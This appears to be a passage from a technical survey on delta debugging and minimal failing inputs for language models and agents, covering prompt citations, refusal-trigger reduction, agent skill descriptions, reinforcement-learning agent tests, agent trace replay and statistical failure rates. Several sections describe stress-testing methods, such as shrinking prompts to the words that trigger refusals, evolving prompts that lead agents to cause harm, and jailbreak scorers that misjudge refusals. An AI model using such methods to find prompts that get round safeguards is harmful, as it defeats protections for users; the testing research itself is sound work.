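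Treating the majority answer as correct fails when the model is usually wrong, as in Zhu and colleagues' example. Seven of ten runs answer "yes" to the question about accounts and three answer "no", so the scoring treats "no" as the failure. But Zhu and colleagues earlier describe "yes" as incorrect. A developer who followed these scores would look for the passages that led the model to the right answer.

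### Can the citations be trusted?

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. They tested their citations in two ways with 11 models, using questions about family trees.

The first test checked whether the models quoted real passages. In 1,320 responses, the quotations nearly always matched the marked text in meaning, although some models left out a few words. However, a model can quote a passage accurately without having used it.

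The second test removed passages and measured how often the models still answered correctly. Without the cited passages, 10 of the 11 models were correct at most 5% of the time. The exception, Llama 4 Maverick, was correct 23.3% of the time because it sometimes found a longer route through the family tree. Every model was always correct when given only the cited passages and never correct when given no text.

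So the cited passages were necessary and sufficient for correct answers to these questions. But the questions suited the method because each answer had to come from particular facts in the text. Instructions, examples and the order of the material can also influence a model, and its citations may not include them. The test also covered correct answers, while debugging requires explaining wrong ones.

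Nova Lite's results suggest that this difference matters. The model answered correctly 71.7% of the time with the full text and 100% of the time with only the cited passages, so something in the uncited text must have contributed to its wrong answers. Unless the wrong runs cited different passages, keeping only the cited passages would remove the failure.

The tester can easily detect this by checking that the input still fails after the first cut. If it does, the tester has a shorter failing input even if the model's stated reasons weren't the real ones, because the citations served only as a guess about what to delete first. If it doesn't, the tester can go back to the full input, having lost only the time for one test.

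Zhu and colleagues' method of testing groups of passages weakens this check. They write the start of the model's response, including only the citations they want to test, and let the model finish it. This tests whether the model gives the wrong answer when someone else has chosen its citations, whereas in normal use the model chooses them itself. To show that the three paragraphs cause the error on their own, a tester would have to send only those paragraphs and let the model write the whole response.

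### Shortening prompts that work

Delta debugging can also shorten a prompt that already works. Alfageeh and colleagues used it to cut a few-shot prompt by about two-thirds, and the remaining text was mostly structure. Labels for the prompts in the example lost 42.6% of their characters on average, while notes on how one prompt related to the next lost 72.6%.

The shortened examples didn't always reproduce the original formulas when rerun. Alfageeh and colleagues ran each one ten more times on the model that had produced it. At temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, four of the six models reproduced the formulas every time. Qwen 2.5 72B dropped conditions from some formulas, and Mistral Small 24B left out a formula in some runs. At temperature 0.5, three of the six models reproduced the formulas every time. Each shortened example had already passed the test function twice,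 so passing twice did not guarantee that an example would pass again.

A minimal prompt for one model may not be enough for another. Alfageeh and colleagues tried each shortened example on the other five models, 30 combinations in all. At temperature 0, eight combinations gave perfect results and another eight produced no usable output. The example shortened for Qwen 2.5 32B worked on none of the other models. Longer shortened examples generally transferred better, perhaps because the shortest ones rely on behavior specific to one model.

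Larger models usually needed less text. Llama 3.3 70B kept about 14% of the characters, while Llama 3.1 8B kept about 48%. But Mistral Small 24B kept more than either, so size is only part of the explanation. All these results come from one worked example of 1,749 characters and two tasks.

### Shortening the skills of agents

*SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shortens *skills*, which are packaged instructions that a coding agent loads when it needs them. Each skill has a short description, which the agent uses to decide whether to load it, and a longer body of instructions. *SkillReducer* applies delta debugging only to the descriptions.

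Each fragment is a clause that expresses one idea, such as "JWT authentication". The test function gives a language model several requests and six skills to choose from: the target, four with similar descriptions, and one that another model wrote to be easily confused with the target. A shortened description is accepted if the model picks the target for every request. After ddmin finishes, a language model rephrases each remaining clause more briefly and smooths the result.

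Gao and colleagues then checked the shortened descriptions in Claude Code, a real coding agent. Of 600 skills, 64 didn't load even with their original descriptions. Among the other 536:

- 252 loaded correctly with the shortened description;
- 245 loaded correctly only after the program had put back between one and three deleted clauses;
- 39 still didn't load reliably, so the program restored the original description.

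More than half of the shortened descriptions failed in the real agent after passing the simulated test. The rephrasing, rather than the deletions, may have caused some of these failures. Gao and colleagues report that the method preserved correct loading for all 536 skills, but the program guaranteed this by going back to the original whenever nothing shorter worked.

The descriptions shrank by 48% on average. For 429 of the 600 skills, the original description was missing or very short, so Gao and colleagues first generated a new one and measured the reduction from that. The 56.5% reduction for the 171 skills that already had longer descriptions gives a better idea of the savings.

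In a test on 50 skills, shortening only the descriptions had little effect on the agent's average task score, which was 0.939 with the originals and 0.925 with the shorter descriptions. A separate procedure, which sorts the text of a skill by type, shortened the bodies by 39%. With shorter bodies, 25.3% of the 600 skills scored higher and 14.0% scored lower. Gao and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of text that distracted the agent.

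### What each study proves

The studies use "minimal" for results of different strength. The table compares each study's description of its results with what its procedure establishes when every label is correct and repeatable.

| Study | How the authors describe the result | What the procedure establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Suneja and colleagues | The "bare minimum excerpt" that the network needs | At best 1-minimal among programs that compile |
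| Zhou and colleagues | A 1-minimal trigger, possibly one of several | 1-minimal in words if one sentence is left, otherwise in sentences |
| Zhu and colleagues | A minimal set in which every passage is necessary | 1-minimal among the cited passages, with citations chosen by the tester |
| Alfageeh and colleagues | The "minimal necessary subset" of the prompt | 1-minimal for one model and two tasks |
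| Gao and colleagues | 1-minimal, with no smaller subset that works | 1-minimal for the simulated choice of skills, before any rephrasing |

Zhou and colleagues describe their result most accurately. They say they return one trigger per prompt because finding them all would take too many calls to the model, and one is enough for a repair. The high rate of failed repairs on OR-Bench suggests that one often isn't enough.

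Gao and colleagues define a 1-minimal set as one with no working proper subset, which is the definition of subset-minimal. The two properties coincide only if the test function is monotone. They assume this when they describe ddmin, but they don't test it for skill descriptions, and they concede that it can fail for skill bodies.

The algorithm that Suneja and colleagues print may not even guarantee 1-minimality. It doubles the number of parts whenever no test succeeds, and stops once that number exceeds the number of tokens. If six tokens are left and the tests with four parts all fail, it moves to eight parts and stops, without trying to remove the tokens in the two-token parts separately. Standard ddmin would go on to test six parts of one token each, and their actual program may do the same.

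For short prompts, a tester could prove much more with little computation. "Kill" is already a minimum failing input among the prompts that deletion can produce, provided that the model doesn't refuse an empty prompt. Another of DDOR's examples is a 13-word question about writing a misleading email for security training, which DDOR reduces to "create misleading". The last step of ddmin has already shown that neither word triggers a refusal alone. At most 11 more tests, one for each of the other words, would show whether any single word does. For a three-word trigger in an 18-word prompt, checking every single word and every pair takes at most 171 tests, about ten times as many as DDOR uses on average.

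The same proof for the 502 paragraphs in Amazon's service would take about 126,000 tests to rule out each paragraph alone and every pair. If the failure were monotone, three tests could be enough, each on the full input without one of the three paragraphs.

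## How are short failing episodes and action sequences found for agents?

Testers of agents may need to search for a short failing episode, or to cut a long recorded failure down to the few steps that reproduce it. The search methods below find many failing episodes but don't try to make them short. Reduction methods can shrink a failure of more than a hundred steps to about ten. Rerunning those steps confirms that the agent still fails, but it doesn't rule out a shorter failing sequence.

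A tester chooses every word of a prompt but can't choose the agent's actions in an episode. The tester can vary only the conditions around those actions, such as the starting state, the random events in the environment, or a scripted opening after which the agent takes over. If neither the agent nor the environment behaves randomly, each starting state leads to exactly one episode. A tester with 10,000 possible starting states could run them all and know which failing episode is the shortest. Most simulators allow far too many starting states to run them all, because a position or speed can take any value in a range.

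### Starting the agent near danger

Early work dealt with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) tests agents that play Super Mario Bros. The method first runs a depth-first search on the game itself, without the agent, and backs up whenever Mario loses a life. The route that completes the level becomes the *reference trace*. A *boundary state* is a point on this route where one action can make death unavoidable and another leads towards the goal.

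In the paper's small example, the player has two actions, a and b. The search starts with a. Taking a again leads to a dead end, so the search backs up and takes b, then a. From there, a leads to another dead end and b reaches the goal. The reference trace is a, b, a, b, with boundary states after the first and third actions. This gives two tests, one that starts with the scripted action a and one that starts with a, b, a. The agent then takes over for a fixed number of actions, and the test fails if it loses a life. The agent could have avoided the failure, because the reference trace continues safely from the same state.

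The experiments ran each test ten times and gave the agent 40 actions. After 80,000 training episodes, an agent with two moves failed 10% of these tests, while the agent with the most moves failed about 38%. Starting the agent a few steps before or after a boundary state exposed failures that the simple tests missed.

The agent's part of the episode is short because it starts close to danger. The scripted opening may be long, since depth-first search doesn't look for the shortest route, and the agent might never reach that boundary state when it plays from the beginning. A tester could record how many actions the agent took to fail in each test, and the smallest number would be an upper bound on the fewest actions it needs to fail from a winnable position. A lower bound would require testing every winnable position, and the search finds only those on one route.

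Random events also make the boundary states themselves uncertain. To see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c, the search has to repeat an action

log(1 − c) ÷ log(1 − p)

times, which is 22 for p = 0.1 and c = 0.9. That confidence applies to one outcome. With ten such outcomes, the chance of seeing them all is only about 35%.

### Evolving episodes that fail

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) use evolutionary search instead in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They tested their program, STARLA, on two standard control problems. In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and it fails if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of its track. In Mountain Car, the agent drives a weak car out of a valley, and it fails if the car crosses the left edge.

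STARLA starts with 1,500 episodes from random starting positions and makes new ones in two ways. Crossover joins the beginning of one episode to the end of another, at a point where the agent rates its possible actions almost identically in both. Mutation changes one state slightly, for example by altering the angle of the pole, and runs the agent from there. The search favours episodes with a low reward, a high predicted chance of failure, or a small gap between the agent's preferred action and its second choice. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, predicts the chance of failure. It classified 97% of test episodes correctly in Cart-Pole and 99% in Mountain Car.

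To save simulation time, STARLA doesn't run the crossover episodes during the search. At the end, it replays its candidates and discards those the agent doesn't follow. The table compares the average number of failing episodes found by STARLA and by random testing, which ran the same number of episodes.

| Problem | Counts the 1,500 starting episodes? | Episodes run | Failures, STARLA | Failures, random |
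|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | No | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Cart-Pole | Yes | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| Mountain Car | No | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
| Mountain Car | Yes | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

In the first row, about 44% of STARLA's episodes failed, compared with 33% for random testing. That is a modest gain on problems where failures are already common. Zolfagharian and colleagues expect failures to be much rarer in real systems, where a guided search should help more.

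Some of these failures occurred only because the program intervened. If the agent chose a different action from the one in the candidate episode, the program replaced the state the agent saw with the state from the episode and let it choose again. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this by arguing that the two states were usually similar, since the cosine distance between them was below 0.25 in 94% of such cases in Cart-Pole and 99% in Mountain Car. But cosine distance ignores the overall size of the numbers in each state, and 0.25 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees, so the two states could still differ considerably.

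None of STARLA's three measures is episode length, but its search for low rewards still affects length. In Cart-Pole, the agent earns one point per step, so the search favours short episodes, while in Mountain Car it loses one point per step, so the same search favours long ones. A tester who wanted short failures would have to add length as a separate objective. The shortest failure found would still be only an upper bound on the minimum length, because evolutionary search can't rule out episodes it never tries.

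The same limit applies to T-MAP, which evolves prompts that lead agents built on language models to cause harm.

### What changes when a step disappears

Cutting a recorded trace is like cutting a prompt, with the agent's steps as the fragments, except that each step changes the environment in which later steps run. Suppose an agent has to tidy up a working program and takes four steps.

1. It renames a function in file A from "total" to "add_all".
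2. It runs the tests, and they fail because file B still uses the old name.
3. It changes file B to use the new name.
4. It edits file C and introduces a rounding error.

At the end, the rounding test fails and every other test passes. The table shows what happens if a tester runs only some of these steps on a fresh copy of the program.

| Steps kept | Result | Does anything fail? | Is it the recorded failure? |
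|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Rounding test fails | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 3, 4 | Rounding test fails | Yes | Yes |
| 3, 4 | Program crashes | Yes | No |
| 1, 4 | Program crashes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Program crashes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Rounding test fails | Yes | Yes |
| None | All tests pass | No | No |

If any failure counts, a reducer may return step 3 alone, and the developer would then investigate a step that did no harm in the original run. The reducer rejects step 3 if only the recorded failure counts.

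The stricter rule can also leave unnecessary steps in the result. When steps 1, 3 and 4 remain, removing only step 1 or only step 3 crashes the program, and removing only step 4 makes every test pass. These three steps are therefore 1-minimal, although step 4 reproduces the failure by itself. A reducer that removes one step at a time would keep steps 1 and 3, because they have to be removed together.

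Removing a step can also change what the agent sees afterward. Without step 1, the tests in step 2 pass, so the agent has no reason to take step 3. A tester can deal with this in at least three ways.

- Keep the recorded outputs. This takes the least computation, but the shortened trace may then contain a test failure that could not have happened.
- Run the remaining commands again and check the final state. This shows whether those commands are enough to cause the failure, even if the agent would not have chosen them.
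- Run the remaining commands again, then let the agent continue. This shows what the agent does from that point, but the result also depends on its new decisions.

### From 129 steps to 8

*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used the third approach on 298 failed traces of a coding agent trying to repair bugs reported on GitHub. VERSE is a system that improves such agents by editing the prompts, tools and rules around the language model. A step in a trace is one message, which may be the task description, a turn by the model or the output of a tool.

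1. A second language model reads the task, the trace and the failing tests, and proposes a subset of the steps.
2. A program starts a fresh copy of the software and runs the commands in that subset in order.
3. After the last command, the agent continues on its own until it stops.
4. The program runs the task's tests on the result, and accepts the subset only if exactly the same tests fail as in the full trace.

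The median failed trace shrank from 129 steps to 8. The program accepted a reduction for 235 of the 298 traces (78.9%), and for 205 of those it accepted the model's first proposal. For the other 63 traces, none of the model's proposals reproduced the failure, but a subset it didn't propose might have.

In one example, the full trace had 103 steps and ended with 14 failing tests. The model first proposed 8 steps, then 12, but only 5 of the 14 tests failed in each replay, so the program rejected both proposals. The third proposal also had 12 steps, including ten actions from the middle of the trace, six of which wrote to files. The same 14 tests failed in its replay, so the program accepted it.

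A looser rule would have selected the 8-step proposal, just as a looser test function gave a shorter input for the Unix utility FLEX. A developer might then have fixed the cause of five failing tests but not the cause of the other nine.

The 12 steps in the accepted subset are enough to lead to this failure, but they may not all be necessary, because the model chose the subset and nobody reports having tried to remove each step. If the agent behaved the same way each time, twelve more replays, each leaving out one step, would show whether the subset is 1-minimal. Showing that it is subset-minimal could take 4,094 replays. Proving that no set of 11 or fewer steps reproduces the failure would take about 226 trillion replays, if every step could be removed independently of the others.

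The "8 steps" result is weaker than it sounds because the agent keeps working after the last replayed command. The failing run is therefore longer than the subset, and the agent may make new mistakes. It is unlikely to break the same 14 tests by accident, but a match is much less convincing when only one test fails.

The other problem is that the tests for these tasks include some that fail until somebody fixes the bug. If an agent's edits fix nothing and break nothing, the same tests fail as if it had never edited a file, so the shortest action sequence that reproduces the failure is an empty one. In 5 of the 235 accepted subsets, the failure did appear without any edit by the agent. The other 230 contain at least one edit, but the failure may not need it. Running the tests on the untouched software would show which failures were there before the agent acted.

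VERSE's own replay tool is stricter in that it stops after the recorded commands and calls no model, so new decisions by the agent can't affect the result. The figures above come from the other kind of replay, and the reductions might differ with this tool.

### Reading a trace and rerunning it

Reading a trace may not be enough to identify the step that caused a failure, because a faulty step does not always make the run fail. Wang and colleagues inserted known faults into 297 successful traces and reran them. In 3,868 attempts, 35.7% of the faults turned success into failure. The rate depended strongly on the type of fault. Duplicating a retry loop caused failure 99.2% of the time, while shortening the agent's context did so 0.4% of the time.

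A model then diagnosed 1,354 of the failed runs. Its list of possible fault types included the right one 98.7% of the time, but it named the exact step only 36.9% of the time and came within one step 57.3% of the time. In 22.6% of 208 failed traces from a separate collection, its first choice matched a step that human annotators had marked, compared with 9.7% for a random guess. Reading a trace is therefore a good way to choose which steps to test, but it isn't reliable enough to replace the tests.

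Changing the suspected step gives more direct evidence. One edit at the diagnosed step led to success in 50.3% of the 298 failed traces, and up to five edits raised this to 67.1%. A repair counted only if a second replay also succeeded. Some repairs may still be luck, because the same agent had solved all of these tasks in another run and might have succeeded on a retry without any edit.

It is less clear whether short traces help developers improve an agent. In one experiment with smaller models, VERSE solved 32.71% of test tasks with all its tools but without its self-improvement feature. It solved 30.86% without trace reduction, failure diagnosis or the record of earlier fixes, and 30.25% when only the record was removed. Diagnosis and trace reduction therefore showed no benefit without the record. But each figure comes from one run of the optimizer, and separate runs can differ by several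 points.

### A guarantee for successful repairs

*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) shortens traces with a fixed algorithm instead of a model's proposals. It starts from successful repairs and removes unnecessary edits. The test function checks for success instead of failure, as it does when shortening a prompt that works.

TRIM discards the steps in which the agent only read or searched, and keeps the edits that survive in the final patch (the set of changes to the code). No model runs during the reduction, so the agent can't react to a missing step. TRIM first tries to remove all the edits the agent made between two test runs, then all the edits to one file, and finally single edits. It starts with the latest group each time, and accepts a removal if the tests still pass and the patch gets shorter.

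In one case, an agent repaired a memory leak in the Linux kernel on its third attempt. Its patch had five edits that changed 21 lines, including edits left over from the two failed attempts. TRIM removed those, then two of the three edits from the third attempt. The remaining edit changed three lines and matched the human developer's repair.

The algorithm has two variants. TRIM-NG makes one pass at each group size, while TRIM-G repeats passes at each size until one removes nothing. Mathai and colleagues state that TRIM-G's result is 1-minimal.

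TRIM guarantees only that removing any one edit from its final patch would either break a test or fail to shorten the patch. Suppose one edit adds ten lines and a later edit deletes four of them, but the program works with or without those four lines. Removing the later edit would make the patch longer, so TRIM keeps it, although the tests don't need it. The guarantee also applies only to whole edits, so an unnecessary line inside a necessary edit stays.

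The table compares the methods on repairs by CrashFixer, an agent for Linux kernel bugs. Delta debugging removed blocks of neighbouring changed lines instead of the agent's edits.

| Method | Changed lines removed | Test runs |
|---|---|---|
| TRIM-NG | 32.0% | about 2,400 |
| TRIM-G | 32.9% | about 2,600 |
| Delta debugging | 31.5% | about 5,200 |

The two variants of TRIM gave the same patch for 96.4% of the traces. A test run on the kernel takes about 30 minutes, so the guarantee added roughly 100 hours of testing. TRIM needed about half as many runs as delta debugging because the agent's attempts already group edits that depend on one another.

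Many of these reduced patches are also minimum in the number of edits, though Mathai and colleagues don't claim this. The patches averaged 1.35 edits, so at least 65% had exactly one, which is the fewest possible because a patch with no edits leaves the bug in place. A different single edit might still change fewer lines.

The guarantee covers only what the tests check. On 330 repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of Python bugs, 327 of the shortened patches also passed hidden tests that TRIM had not used. Asking a language model to shorten its own patch was less reliable. Depending on the agent and the instructions, between 3.8% and 44.9% of the results were unusable, for example because the bug had returned or the patch had grown. VERSE also relies on a model's suggestions, but replaying them filters out those that don't work.

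TRIM's method does not seem to require a successful repair. If its test function checked that the same tests still failed, the repeated variant could reduce the edits in a failed trace with the same guarantee.

### Predicting replays

Replays are slow, and removing each step of a 129-step trace in turn takes 129 replays. In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) train a model to predict the replay results, so a new trace needs no replays.

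The training data came from removing events such as messages, tool calls and memory writes from traces and rerunning the rest. Each event received a score for how much its removal changed the outcome, the system's state and the path of the run. A model made of 400 small decision trees then learned to rank events by this score from 13 features, such as how central an event is in the flow of messages. Scoring a new trace takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

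Accuracy is the share of the most influential events, according to replay, that appear in the model's top five. It was 0.95 for new traces of familiar types and 0.93 for types absent from the training data. A simpler model with the same features scored 0.73. In a separate comparison, five events chosen at random scored 0.45, so finding some of the influential events is not especially hard. Five events chosen by replay scored only 0.89 in that comparison. A predictor can't score higher than the replays it imitates on the same measure, so the two comparisons probably calculate averages differently.

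Results were much lower on failures that people had labelled. Who&When is a benchmark of 184 failed traces from multi-agent systems, with the decisive mistake in each marked by hand. Cha and colleagues trained a similar model on these traces, which lack many of the original features. Its first choice was correct for 37% of the algorithm-generated traces and 24% of the longer, hand-made ones, compared with 14% and 5% for random guessing. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, reached 39% and 19%, so the small model did about as well without calling a language model.

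The 0.93 may not hold for deployed agents. Most of the training traces were adapted from question-answering, mathematics and coding datasets, and the replays were deterministic, while real agents can act differently on each run.

A tester can use a ranking of single events to decide which steps to try removing first, but has to replay the shortened trace to know whether it still fails in the same way. In the tidying example, removing step 1 or step 3 crashes the whole program, while removing step 4 repairs one test, so a score based on the size of the change could rank the two harmless steps above the one that caused the failure.

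## What does minimal mean when the system answers differently each time?

If a system can answer the same input differently on each run, the input has a failure rate instead of just failing or passing. The tester has to choose what rate counts as failing, and a minimal failing input is minimal only for that choice. Because the tester can only estimate the rate, every claim of minimality has some chance of being wrong. Reducing that chance takes many more runs, especially when the claim is that an input doesn't fail.

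### Failure as a rate

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. Even at temperature 0, the label changed for 5% to 12% of the requests, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature 0 to rounding differences on graphics processors and to inconsistent labels from the judge.

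For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the verdict from many runs 92.5% of the time. However, the model refused most of these requests almost every time, and Larsen found that labels were less stable for requests that a model sometimes complied with. Delta debugging tests many such borderline inputs, since it removes text until the failure is about to disappear. Single runs would probably agree less often there.

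Let p(x) be the failure rate of an input x, meaning the probability that a single run on x fails, and let θ be the threshold the tester chooses. The claims about minimality then become:

| Claim | Meaning at threshold θ |
|---|---|
| Failing | p(x) ≥ θ |
| 1-minimal | p(x) ≥ θ, and removing any single fragment takes the rate below θ |
| Subset-minimal | p(x) ≥ θ, and every proper subset of x has a rate below θ |
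| Minimum | p(x) ≥ θ, and every input with a lower cost has a rate below θ |

Once θ is fixed, each input's failure rate either reaches it or doesn't, so the relations between these claims stay the same. But whether the test function is monotone now depends on θ. If adding a sentence lowers the failure rate from 90% to 60%, the function isn't monotone at a threshold of 80%, though it may still be at 50%.

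The minimum also depends on the threshold θ. *Minimizing GUI Event Traces* (Clapp, Bastani and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that shrinks long sequences of random taps on Android apps to the few that open a particular screen. In a food-delivery app, one tap opens the login screen, but about half the time the app starts with a dialog that blocks that tap. The method found three taps that work either way. If there is no dialog, the first tap opens the login screen and the other two do nothing. If there is one, the second tap closes it and the third opens the login screen. The single tap is a minimum at a threshold of 40%, but it no longer qualifies at 90%.

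Lowering the failure-rate threshold can only shorten the shortest failing input or leave its length unchanged, because every input that fails at the higher threshold also fails at the lower one. A developer who wants to reproduce a bug reliably might choose 90%, while a tester worried about rare harmful answers might choose 1%. Boa, the program that searches a model's possible answers to one prompt, instead applies its threshold to the probability of each answer. Many harmful answers that each fall below that threshold can still add up to a high failure rate.

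### The chance of a wrong removal

Suppose an input counts as failing if its failure rate is at least 50%, and a reducer has cut a prompt to 12 fragments. Removing any one of them would lower the failure rate to 20%, so the reducer should keep all 12. If it runs each shortened prompt only once, each has a 20% chance of failing on that run and being mistaken for a valid reduction. The chance of at least one wrong removal is 1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93%.

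Running each shortened prompt several times and taking the majority label reduces this risk.

| Runs per removal | Chance that one removal wrongly looks valid | Chance of at least one wrong removal in 12 | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 93% | 12 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 51% | 60 |
| 9 | 2.0% | 21% | 108 |
| 15 | 0.4% | 5% | 180 |

The tester can stop as soon as one label has a majority of the planned runs. With 15 planned runs and a true rate of 20%, this takes about ten runs on average, so the total falls from 180 to about 120 without changing any verdict.

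These figures assume a wide gap between 20% and the threshold. If a removal leaves a rate of 45%, a majority of 15 runs wrongly accepts it 35% of the time. Telling 45% from 50% with a 5% chance of error either way takes roughly 1,100 runs, and telling 49% from 50% takes about 27,000. A majority of 15 can also wrongly reject a removal. If the removal leaves a rate of 60%, this happens 21% of the time, and the result keeps a fragment it doesn't need.

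Clapp and colleagues note that the number of runs needed grows without limit as a rate approaches the threshold θ, so no fixed number can establish exact 1-minimality in every case. They instead use a weaker property, calling an input *approximately 1-minimal* if its rate is at least θ − ε, for a small tolerance ε, and removing any single fragment takes the rate below θ. They run each candidate 20 times and accept it if at least 18 runs succeed, which corresponds to θ = 90%, and they set ε = 5%.

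Errors also build up over a long reduction. Clapp and colleagues estimate a probability above 95% that a sequence accepted by this rule has a true rate of at least 85%. After 20 such decisions, the simplest lower bound on the chance that all of them were right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

In studies of prompts, Zhu and colleagues repeat each test to account for varying answers, while Zhou and colleagues define a refusal trigger without specifying a refusal rate.

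### Testing the final input again

Even with repeated runs, a reducer tends to overestimate the failure rate of its result, because the candidates it keeps passed partly by luck. In the food-delivery app, Clapp and colleagues found two sequences that open the screen for creating an account, one with five taps and one with four of the same taps. In 300 further runs, the longer sequence succeeded about 89% of the time and the shorter one about 84%. A rule requiring at least 18 successes in 20 runs would accept the longer sequence 62% of the time and the shorter one 36% of the time, so which one a reducer returns depends largely on chance.

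The remedy is to rerun the final input on samples that were not used to choose it. Clapp and colleagues ran each result another 20 times, and most succeeded at least 18 times. One sequence for the shopping app Etsy succeeded only 7 times. Chance can hardly explain such a drop, so the app had probably begun to behave differently. Many apps depend on network responses, and a language model hosted on a company's servers can also change between tests.

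Clapp and colleagues also applied ordinary delta debugging, with one run per candidate, to 28 sequences that their method had already shortened. It shortened eight of them further, from an average of 8.75 taps to 6.25, but those eight then succeeded in an average of 9.38 runs out of 20, down from 17.25. One sequence went from 23 taps and 11 successes to 15 taps and one success.

The method reduced sequences of 500 taps to an average of 4.57 for commercial apps and 3.05 for open-source ones. Using 15 emulated phones in parallel, it took about 25 hours per sequence for commercial apps and 14 hours for open-source ones.

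### Delta debugging for elevators and a robot

The tester can also compare each shortened input with the original instead of setting a fixed threshold. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) do this in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* for software-controlled machines, which they test in simulators.

The first system Valle and colleagues tested, from the manufacturer Orona, assigns elevators to passengers. It uses a genetic algorithm, which makes random choices, so the same passengers can produce different assignments. They used six inputs, each a full day of real traffic with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers. The second system is the Leo Rover, a small wheeled robot that a neural network steers around simulated copies of three Formula 1 circuits. Its behaviour varies because of the physics simulator, image processing time, and delays in messages between its parts.

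Valle and colleagues first discard everything after the failure. They then repeatedly halve the part they might remove, looking for the latest starting point from which the failure still occurs. They compare three algorithms.

- The baseline algorithm runs every candidate 30 times. It groups the original failures by similarity and tries to reproduce the most common kind. It accepts a candidate if this failure occurs about as often as before and has similar characteristics.
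- The speculative algorithm runs each candidate once and keeps shortening while the result resembles the original failure. When it doesn't, the algorithm runs the candidate 30 times and, if necessary, returns to an earlier version. It also checks its final answer with 30 runs.
- The environment-aware algorithm adds an earlier step to the speculative one. It first tries to start from a stable moment, such as one when all the elevators have stopped.

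Each original elevator input took 224 to 369 seconds to run, so running one 30 times takes about two to three hours. The speculative algorithm had a lower median running time than the baseline in all nine scenarios, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. It also removed more of the time before the failure, significantly so in five scenarios. Both algorithms removed more when the failure came late in the original run. The environment-aware algorithm rarely saved time, and on one elevator input it took on average 43 minutes longer than the speculative one. It reduced another elevator input significantly further, but made no significant difference for the robot.

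The shortened inputs reproduced the failure more often than the originals. For three of the six elevator inputs, the shortened versions from both the baseline and the speculative algorithm reproduced it every time. For the robot, the speculative algorithm's median reproduction rate was 100% on two circuits and above 80% on the third. Valle and colleagues suggest that a shorter run has fewer random events that could steer the system away from the failure. The starting point probably matters too, because a robot that starts just before a bend it can't handle is already in the dangerous position, while in the full run it may not get there. The higher rate therefore shows how easily a developer can reproduce the failure, not how often it would happen in normal use.

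Their acceptance rule is fairly loose. It treats two failure rates as similar if the odds ratio is below 1.68. If the original fails in 15 of 30 runs and a shortened input fails in 12 of 30, the odds ratio is 1.5, which meets this condition. The rule also treats failures as alike when a statistical test finds no significant difference between them, but such a test can easily miss a real difference when there are few failures.

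The results are not necessarily minimal either. Valle and colleagues define a minimal input as one for which no smaller subset of the original fails, but their algorithms change only the starting point. They keep any irrelevant passenger in the middle of the remaining traffic, so the result may not even be 1-minimal. If an earlier starting point passes, repeated halving can also miss a later one that fails.

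### Showing that an input doesn't fail

A lower bound requires evidence that every smaller input has a failure rate below the threshold. If an input's failure rate is at least θ, the chance that n runs all pass is at most (1 − θ)ⁿ. To exclude a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the tester needs 299 runs without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

If labels never change, checking all 821 inputs that contain at most two fragments of a 40-fragment prompt takes one test per input. The table gives the number of tests needed when each input has a failure rate instead of a fixed label.

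| Failure rate to exclude | Clean runs per input | Runs for 821 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 4,105 |
| 10% | 29 | 23,809 |
| 1% | 299 | 245,479 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,458,895 |

If all 245,479 runs pass, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that none of the 821 inputs has a failure rate of 1% or more. This claim needs no correction for the number of inputs, because an input that did fail at that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing all its runs, however many other inputs there were. The tester does need a correction if some inputs fail and the tester wants to make the same claim about each of the others. Dividing the 5% error among 821 inputs raises the requirement to 966 passing runs each, or about 793,000 in all.

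By the same arithmetic, ruling out a 1% failure rate for every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary takes about four hours at 1,000 queries a second, compared with 50 seconds for one query per token. For pairs of tokens, the time rises from 29 days to about 24 years.

### When the judge is wrong

All these calculations assume that the test function labels each run correctly. *Sensitivity*, written η, is the probability that a judge flags a real failure. The *false-positive rate*, φ, is the probability that it flags an answer that isn't one. If the true failure rate is p, the judge reports a rate of

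q = p · η + (1 − p) · φ.

*Agentic Security* (2026) estimates that simple scorers, which look for phrases such as an agreeable opening, have η ≈ 0.9 and φ ≈ 0.3 against modern models. With such a scorer, the 12 removals that leave a true rate of 20% appear to leave 42%. A majority vote over 15 runs then accepts each wrong removal 26% of the time, and the chance of at least one wrong removal rises from 5% to 97%. More runs would reduce these errors, because 42% is below the 50% threshold. They can't help once the true rate is above 33%, since the measured rate is then above 50%.

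Most of the answers that such a scorer flags may not be real failures. If 5% of the attempts in a search truly cause a failure, the formula implies that only about 14% of the flagged answers are real failures. *Agentic Security* describes a test program that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Delta debugging with that program as the scorer would probably shrink a prompt to whatever words the model repeats when it refuses.

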